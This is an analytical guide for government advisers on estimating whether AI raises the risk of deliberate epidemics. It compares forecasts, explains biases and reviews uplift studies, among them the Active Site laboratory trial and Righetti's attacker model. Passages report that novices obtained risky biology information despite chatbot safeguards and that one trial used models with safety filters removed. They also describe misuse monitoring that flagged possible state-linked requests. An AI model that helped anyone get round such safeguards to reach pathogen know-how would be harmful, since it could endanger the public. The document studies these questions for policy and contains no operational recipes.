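Officials have to specify a risk before they ask for evidence about it. "AI could cause a pandemic" is too vague. No event could prove it false, because "could" covers any chance above zero. Two people who agree with it may also be thinking of different threats, one of a chatbot user in a garage and the other of a state laboratory. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody can say with confidence whether AI increases biological risk without a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. A threat model states who might cause the harm, by what general route, and what stands in the way.

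### From a vague worry to a precise question

A usable question specifies an actor, a cause, a size of harm, a period and a comparison case. The actor could be a group of up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. The cause could be the deliberate release of a pathogen that spreads between people. This excludes laboratory accidents, and it excludes anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person. If the harm is a pandemic, the question should define it with a number, such as more than 100,000 deaths within three years. The period matters because a risk of 1% a year is nearly 10% over a decade.

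The comparison case is the hardest part. If most people use chatbots by 2028, most attackers will too, and some of their attacks would have happened anyway. Suppose ten groups consult a chatbot and then carry out attacks, and eight of them would have done so without it. AI was involved in all ten attacks, but only two depended on it.

We can now state the vague worry as two questions. What is the probability that in 2028 a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or organisation, will deliberately release a pathogen that spreads between people and kills more than 100,000 of them within three years? What would that probability be if AI gave such groups no more help with biology than an internet search? If the answers were 0.3% and 0.2%, AI would be adding 0.1 percentage points to the probability.

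In the second question, only the attackers lack AI. A forecaster who imagined a world with no AI would also remove the systems that help detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, and might reach a different answer. A company deciding whether to release one model needs a different comparison, with a world in which it withholds that model but its competitors' models stay on sale.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and forecasters with proven records. In a survey from May and June 2026, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some respondents argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a route without it is hard to picture. Others thought the routes without AI were substantial risks in their own right. For several questions, the Institute asked people to compare slow AI progress with rapid progress. This is easier to picture, but it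 measures the effect of faster progress rather than the effect of having AI at all, since even the slow case includes capable AI assistants.

### Similar figures for different events

Officials will come across several published percentages that look comparable but answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives experts' forecasts of a human-caused epidemic. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk from lone attackers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts for the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page lists another figure,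 from a public forecasting site.

| Source | What has to happen | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | The year 2028 | 0.3% |
| Righetti | Up to five people acting alone start an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years | Any one year, before AI adds the help he considers | 0.15% |
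| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Five years, 2025–2030 | 21% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Human bioengineering causes a major outbreak in people, animals or plants | Before 2030 | 7% |

The two smallest figures are for different events, neither of which contains the other, although the figures look compatible. An epidemic started by a lone attacker that killed 50,000 people would count only toward Righetti's figure, and a virus released by a state that killed a million would count only toward the Institute's. An anthrax attack that killed 20,000 would count toward neither. The figures are also not independent, because Righetti helped write the Institute's study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues,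 2025).

The Institute's 0.3% is the median expert's unconditional forecast for 2028. It includes whatever help the experts expected AI to be giving by then, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI. In a later question, the Institute added a damage threshold of $1 trillion and included accidents. Any difference between the answers to the two questions may come from the new wording, so readers should not treat it as a trend.

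The threshold for harm can greatly change a probability estimate, even when the respondents and the deadline stay the same. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by the same date, the median estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

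A question also needs a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* counts an event only if reputable sources find it highly likely that bioengineering was the cause, and it excludes any finding about the origins of COVID-19. One forecaster still complained that the condition for plants, the announcement of a new disease outbreak, was too vague. He could not tell whether an outbreak would count if an engineered crop happened to help the disease spread.

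### The survey of 272 experts

If the annual risk were constant, 21% over five years would be about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%. Saeri's experts were not asked about engineered epidemics alone, so the difference doesn't show that they are 15 times as worried about that risk.

To rank 24 kinds of AI risk, Saeri and colleagues recruited people from 37 countries who work on harms from AI. They ran three rounds in late 2025 so that participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The 21% is the average probability they gave to the catastrophic level for "weapons and cyberattacks" if governments and companies add no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average fell to 12%.

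That category covers malware and autonomous, nuclear and biological weapons, used by anyone from individuals to states. An expert could put the chance of catastrophe at 21% while considering the biological risk negligible. Financial damage alone can also meet the definition, so an expert who expected very costly cyberattacks but no deaths could have given a high answer. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year.

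The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" is listed separately, at 21.5%, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helped make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both categories. GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the percentages together.

The choice of respondents may also have raised the figures. The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in scored tournaments. Broad categories are reasonable for ranking 24 risks. The survey is useful evidence that these specialists put weapons and cyberattacks near the top, but it cannot provide a probability for a biological attack.

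News coverage obscured some of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The threshold was actually one million deaths, and financial losses alone could also meet it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave the definition correctly, but in an article about pathogens, so a reader could easily mistake the number for the risk from pathogens.

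### How details and lists change the answer

The details that make a question precise can also distort the answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The analysts made it too when they gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break combined with an invasion of Poland than to the break alone.

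Some psychologists object that people may have understood "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. This objection applies less to another experiment in the same paper, in which different people judged each event. One group estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and their average was 2.2%. The other group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The earthquake made the story easier to believe by giving the flood a cause, but it also excluded floods with any other cause.

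Scenarios written for officials often have this kind of detail. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes a scenario from a February 2025 exercise in which an extremist group used AI to engineer a new strain of enterovirus that killed 60 million people. An exercise needs a story, but each added detail makes the story less probable. Suppose the chance of any deliberate pandemic is 1 in 1,000 a year. If extremist groups would cause half of these pandemics, half of those would involve an engineered virus, and a tenth of those would involve an enterovirus, the chance of this story is 1 in 40,000 a year. It helps to estimate the chance of the broad event first, then the share of it the story represents.

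Splitting an event into its causes can also raise people's estimate of its total probability, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. For unnatural causes, the separate estimates were less accurate, adding up to 53% compared with a single estimate of 32% and a true figure of about 8%.

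Naming a single frightening cause can have a similar effect. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, people would pay $14.12 for cover against any act of terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death for any reason, which includes terrorism. Dread may explain part of the difference, since people were asked for prices rather than probabilities.

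An adviser who asks for the chance of a biological catastrophe, and then for the separate chances of one caused by states, organised groups, lone attackers and accidents, should expect the separate chances to add up to more than the first answer. The list may have reminded people of causes they had forgotten, or it may have made each cause seem too important, and the adviser can't tell which from the gap alone. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, some figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament were sums of separate forecasts for state and non-state use of bioweapons. Such a sum is not comparable with the answer to a single broad question. An adviser can easily ask both ways and report both totals, which shows how much the wording matters.

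### Which attacker to study

Specialists disagree about whether the lone attacker with a virus in the example above is the right actor to study. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that work on AI safety focuses too much on this scenario and neglects states and terrorist groups. They add that testing whether an AI can help with pandemic viruses cannot replace testing it on chemical weapons, explosives or biological agents that do not spread, because the technical steps differ. They also fear missed warnings, since someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

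Righetti had argued for a narrow scenario the year before. His table of possible threats has five types of actor, five types of agent, four ways to acquire the agent and four routes to harm, which makes 400 combinations. Many are implausible, but nobody could study them all in depth. He chose epidemics because they are more likely than most other threats to kill over 100,000 people, and lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. He says that state programmes and anthrax need separate analysis, and that his estimate may be better seen as a lower bound on the total risk. The best-known historical cases fall outside his scenario because Aum Shinrikyo had more than five people working on its weapons and the anthrax letters did not start an epidemic.

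His reason for choosing lone attackers is debatable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that states may gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they have specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Suppose AI raises a lone attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a state programme's from 50% to 60%. The lone attacker's chance rises tenfold and the state's by only a fifth, but the state's rises by over 100 times as many percentage points. Which change adds more danger depends on how many lone attackers and how many states would try, and a state has reason to avoid a disease that could reach its own people.

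The case for several narrow questions is stronger than the case for a single broad one, partly because, as CSET warns, no single safeguard is likely to work against every actor. Insiders, for instance, can get around the identity checks and monitoring that might stop a stranger. But Hersman and Nelson are right that a field can ask a series of defensible narrow questions and still leave most of the danger unexamined. They don't measure how the field divides its attention, but they observe that some AI companies publish tests of pandemic risk without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. A government could commission answers to separate questions about states, groups, insiders and lone attackers, and publish a list of what those questions leave out.

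### A short test for a risk question

Before paying anyone for an estimate, an official can check whether the question answers these points:

1. Who acts? Does the question cover states, organised groups and accidents, or only some of them?
2. What do they do, and with what general kind of agent?
3. How much harm counts? If there are several thresholds, could financial loss alone meet one?
4. When does the period begin and end?
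5. What is the comparison? Whose AI does it remove, and which models stay available?
6. Who will decide whether the event happened, and on what evidence?

The official can then invent half a dozen events, such as a laboratory leak that kills 200,000 people or an epidemic whose origin scientists dispute, and ask two colleagues separately which events would count. If they disagree, the question needs rewriting.

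## Reading the evidence on what AI adds

To compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have only the internet, a forecaster needs to know the uplift from AI. Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. Nobody has measured uplift in a real attack, so officials have to rely on indirect evidence.

Tests of a model's answers to biology questions, with no person involved, are the furthest from real harm. Studies of people using models at a computer are a little closer, and laboratory trials are closer still. Reports from AI companies about suspicious users are the closest, but they have no comparison group, so they provide very little reliable evidence about uplift.

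### Benchmarks, and mistaking a score for a risk

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. It is a form of capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do rather than estimating the harm that follows. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models.

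Benchmarks are easy to rerun on each new model, so they show trends well. They also used to offer some reassurance, because a model that did worse than experts on written questions was unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer use them to rule out danger.

But a high score doesn't show that an attack is likely. The 94% is a share of virologists, not the chance that somebody with the model could make a virus. Suppose a lone attacker who knows what to do has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the materials, doing the laboratory work and escaping notice. If AI raises the chance that he knows what to do from 30% to 90%, his overall chance of success rises from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. That tripling might justify action, but treating the 90% as his chance of success would overstate it by a factor of a thousand.

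Some newer tests ask models to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND studied seven LLM agents, which are models set up to operate other software. They wanted to know whether the agents could run biological design tools, which novices struggle to use. Many of the models scored about 80% when asked which tool did a particular job, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate the two tools in the case studies, but most did so inconsistently. Several models also refused many of the riskier requests, so a low score on a test like this can reflect a safeguard rather than a lack of ability.

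AI companies run their own tests too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The model could not rely on memory because the results were unpublished, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, and the sample is small. Another test, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out on its own. The simulation probably leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

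OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, notes that older benchmarks built on images from published papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that laboratory work involves. OpenAI therefore wrote 100 tasks that use raw data. The company wants scientists to find its models useful and governments to consider them safe, so it has reasons both to show off their skill in biology and to play it down. This doesn't make its results wrong, but a company that designs its own tests also decides which dangers to look for.

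### Studies of people at a computer

A benchmark cannot show what a person would do with a model's answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied that question in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between chatbots and the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks with or without chatbots. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

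Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with chatbots also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, though the experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

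This is good evidence that chatbots help novices answer hard questions in biology, but the size of the effect is less certain. The same ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight benchmarks. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than most novices. A few found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. SecureBio staff had also developed some of the tests. Hindustan Times reports that Zhang moved from Scale AI to OpenAI in June 2026, after the paper came out.

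The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A larger study in medicine found a similar problem. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), researchers gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. Chatbots do very well on medical exams, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who used a search engine or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and they found it hard to tell its good advice from its bad. Someone asking about a virus could have the same difficulties, at least until people get better at using these systems.

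Experts may benefit more from a model. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic ran on its own models, 33 biologists with PhD-level training planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Anthropic chose the task and the marking scheme, and outsiders cannot check the marks because it would be unsafe to show them the plans.

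### The Active Site trial

Few researchers have tested novices in a laboratory. In an early pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The group with AI did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

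*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, run for Active Site, a research non-profit. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

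The five tasks represented skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
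|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants, though the one for growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant: 80% of those with LLMs succeeded, against 63% of those without. People with LLMs also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and on most tasks they tended to get further before they failed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

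The trial left out some of the obstacles an attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. Outsiders have since been able to analyse the participants' conversations, a much stronger check than most company tests allow.

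### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The gap between 5.2% and 6.6% is far from significant, but the trial cannot show that LLMs made no difference. If two more people with LLMs had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

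The trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes than there were. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The best estimate was that LLMs multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If we apply the first interval to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the rate with LLMs could be from about 4.5% to 15.5%.

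The trial also does not establish that LLMs make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Both intervals include no benefit, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. An official who needs a working figure for mid-2025 models could reasonably assume a modest benefit with a wide range. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, and anyone who believed that those models made an average novice ten times as likely to succeed should have changed their mind.

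### Applying a 2025 result to 2026 models

According to the METR post, written by someone who helped run the trial, AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. An official who cites them in late 2026 is describing models more than a year old.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give some idea of how much this matters. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' LLM conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose components at a computer before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, of the 60 people with LLMs who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This made it look as if most of them had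 failed for lack of practical skill.

Many of the 56 had requested wrong components along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implied. The LLMs had often given bad advice on a step where they should have been most useful.

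The SecureBio and RAND team found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If a better model had got all 60 people past the computer step and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed later anyway.

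So the trial doesn't show that LLMs are of little use to novices in late 2026. The new analysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, though it doesn't show that they are of great use, and only another trial could confirm the increase. METR proposes running a trial about every six months, with benchmarks in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark, but it also needed a team of four for over a year. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards after a bad result, so it would not work for a model that the developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded it.

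SecureBio has argued more generally against relying on novices' lack of practical skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of novices managed to grow cells with only the internet for help, a task thought to depend on tacit knowledge. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Lack of practical skill seems to be a serious obstacle to completing the whole sequence, though a weak one for some of its parts.

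### Reports of attempted misuse

No trial can show whether people outside the study are trying to misuse a model. Officials depend largely on the companies for this information. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported about 35 potentially concerning research efforts. Some of the requests seemed to come from state laboratories abroad, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which was summarising an analysis in The New York Times.

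The report is evidence that people with relevant skills ask LLMs about dangerous pathogens. It cannot show uplift, partly because Anthropic blocked several of the attempts, and partly because a scientist in a state laboratory might have found the same information within a day from colleagues or a library.

Even a very accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations about biology in a month, and 100 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the rest would flag 90 malicious conversations and about 100 innocent ones. Human reviewers can correct only some of these mistakes.

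The count could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who disguised their purpose or used another company's model. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, similarly points out that nobody knows how many past biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too hard.

Anthropic had an interest in how people read its report. Two days after the company published it, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI and a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons. The report supported his case and presented Anthropic as a company whose safeguards work. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, praised the monitoring on the condition that the company's account was accurate. Only Anthropic can see the conversations, but an independent reviewer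 could test its account if given a random sample of those it flagged and another of those it let through.

### How the sceptical case has aged

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, made the sceptical case in December 2024. It reviewed the research available at the time and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. It concluded that the LLMs and biological tools of the day did not pose an immediate risk, and called for sound threat models and robust tests. In March 2025 the US National Academies reached a similar view of design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Their committee thought that AI could help design molecules such as toxins, but that no existing tool could design an entirely new virus.

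Later results have weakened the second of these conclusions more than the first. The 16 bacteria-infecting viruses from Stanford and the Arc Institute show that AI can now design a working viral genome. But the scientists first trained their model further on a family of closely related viruses, and it generated hundreds of thousands of genomes to yield those 16. The model's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Designing a new human virus may be much harder, so the National Academies' statement is out of date, but it is not wrong about the danger people care about most.

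The sceptics asked for better studies of LLMs and now have some. The computer-based results from Zhang and colleagues make it hard to argue that LLMs give novices nothing beyond an internet search. The Active Site trial, which met many of the sceptics' demands on method, found no clear benefit in the laboratory. Endy still thought in September 2026 that chatbots had added relatively little to the overall risk, and he was more concerned about where models built for biological research might lead. An official can reasonably agree with him, but should base that view on evidence from 2026, because the 2024 review cannot support conclusions about models developed after it was written.

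### Accepting only congenial studies

Someone who fears AI can cite the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and someone who thinks the fear is exaggerated can cite the Active Site trial. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by suggesting other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. People who guessed that the numbers had to go up by two would suggest a set like 8, 10, 12, learn that it fitted, and become more confident in the wrong answer. Only 21% found the rule. The others could have discovered their mistake by trying a set that they expected to fail.

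People who read both studies may still hold them to different standards, even though the studies share flaws. In both, participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which could have affected how hard they tried. Both also used old models of the same generation. A sceptic may raise the first flaw only against the Scale AI and SecureBio study, while a worried reader may raise the second only against the Active Site trial. An adviser can guard against this by writing down, before seeing a study's results, which flaws would make it unusable, and then applying the same list to every study.

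The two studies are compatible because one measured people's answers and the other measured their hands-on laboratory work. Together, they suggest that mid-2025 LLMs greatly improved novices' answers but improved their laboratory work modestly, if at all. This conclusion doesn't fully support either side of the debate, but it is a better starting point for an estimate than either study alone.

### Questions to ask of a new study

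An adviser who receives a new result can ask the people who produced it:

- Did you measure answers, written plans or physical results? How much would somebody still have to do after succeeding at your task?
- Who took part? A study of students may say little about a trained scientist or a state programme.
- What did the comparison group have? A comparison with the internet measures something different from a comparison with last year's model.
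- Which models did you test, and were their safeguards on? With safeguards off, a study measures what a model can do, and with them on, it measures what the public can get from it.
- How large an effect could you have missed? Please give the range of effects that fits the data, as well as whether the result was significant.
- Did you choose the main measure before you saw the results?
- Who paid for the work, who wrote the tests, and which outsiders have seen the raw data?

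Before either of them reads the results, the adviser should also ask the minister what finding would change the decision. If no finding would, there is little point in commissioning the study.

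## Estimating the probability and the loss

Even with a perfect measurement of uplift, analysts who want to know the risk of a catastrophe must also estimate how many people would try to cause one, how many of them the authorities would stop, and how many people would die if an attack succeeded. They can count similar past events, break the risk into factors and estimate each one, or collect forecasts from specialists and from people with good forecasting records. Published estimates of the risk from AI and biology often mix these methods, so it helps to know which parts of an estimate rest on data and which on judgement.

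### Counting past events

Base rates work best when an event has happened often and conditions have stayed much the same. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Williams, who wrote about the biological questions, reports that teams could find a base rate for natural disease. They usually estimated a 0.1% to 0.5% annual chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population within five years, depending on which centuries they counted. The most common figures, 0.3% to 0.35%, would mean a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters settled on a lower chance, apparently because they thought medicine and public health had reduced the danger.

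The teams had more trouble with biological weapons. They disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks or also suspected and attempted ones. Most teams counted only events that would have met the question's definition, and for most of the questions there were none.

The probability of a catastrophe can be above zero even if none has been recorded. Laplace's rule of succession estimates it by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then dividing the first by the second. Fifty years without a catastrophe gives 1 in 52, or 1.9% a year, and a hundred years gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. When no events have been recorded, the estimate depends largely on the choice of reference class. In this example, looking back another fifty years nearly halves the estimate, although nothing about today's attackers has changed.

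A reference class can still supply part of an estimate. Nobody has data on deliberate pandemics, but natural pandemics are a reasonable guide to how many people a released virus might kill.

### The GovAI model

Breaking an event into factors lets an analyst use data where they exist and guess only the rest. Righetti used six factors to estimate the risk from lone attackers. He started with the number of people who have the relevant education and enough money. He then estimated what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, what share of those could do it in the real world without being stopped, and what share would try in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the number of people it would kill.

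The table shows his main inputs before accounting for the AI assistance he considers. The two rows marked "product" come from multiplying his figures.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
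| Capable people (product) | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Attacks per year (product) | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

(In the GovAI report, the label on the third row describes people whom the authorities would catch or stop, but the figures make sense only as success rates. The report's summary also has 33% where its later tables have 26%.)

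The expected number of attacks adds up to about 0.008 a year, or a 0.8% annual chance of one. Righetti thinks a release has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which brings the annual risk of such an epidemic to 0.16%. His published figure is 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. In a laboratory trial, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a flu virus from 1% to 11%. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel from the national security community rates as satisfactory. He assumes that such an AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs, raise everyone else's to 1%, and double the share of people without PhDs who would try, because more people attempt something they expect to work. If nobody adds new safeguards, the annual risk rises to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15%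 to 13%. The Active Site trial did not find an improvement close to ten percentage points from mid-2025 models, though its participants and tasks were different.

In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks in the table before AI, while science and engineering graduates account for about 60% with AI.

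### Why the medians do not multiply

Righetti's arithmetic doesn't quite work. The table's counts of capable people add up to about 124,000, but he reports 89,000. He also gives 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports about 2,000.

The discrepancies arise because he rounded his inputs and ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying single numbers. He gave each factor a range of plausible values, and a computer drew a value from each range and combined them, 100,000 times. The headline figures are the medians, or middle results, of those runs. When the ranges are lopsided, the median can differ from the result of combining the median of each range.

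The discrepancy in deaths has a simpler cause. The 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If that range is symmetrical on a log scale, the median is 1 million, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. Multiplying 1 million by 0.15% gives 1,500, which is much closer to his 2,000.

### The inputs that matter most

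Most of the uncertainty in Righetti's result comes from two inputs: how many biology PhDs would ever try to cause an epidemic, and how bad the worst epidemics would be. No laboratory trial can measure either. He says experts disagree about the share of people who would try and that the evidence is weak, although security agencies may have private data.

Ability and willingness also multiply each other's effects. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to 1 in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. His assumption that AI would double people's willingness is therefore important. The method in the table gives a risk with AI of 1.1% if the doubling is included and about 0.7% if it is not.

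He had to improvise an estimate of how long attackers would persist, using terrorist case studies and a survey. He estimated that about half give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 4% would last two years. He checked this against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. If he is right, an AI that helped only the most patient attackers would add little to the risk, because there are so few of them.

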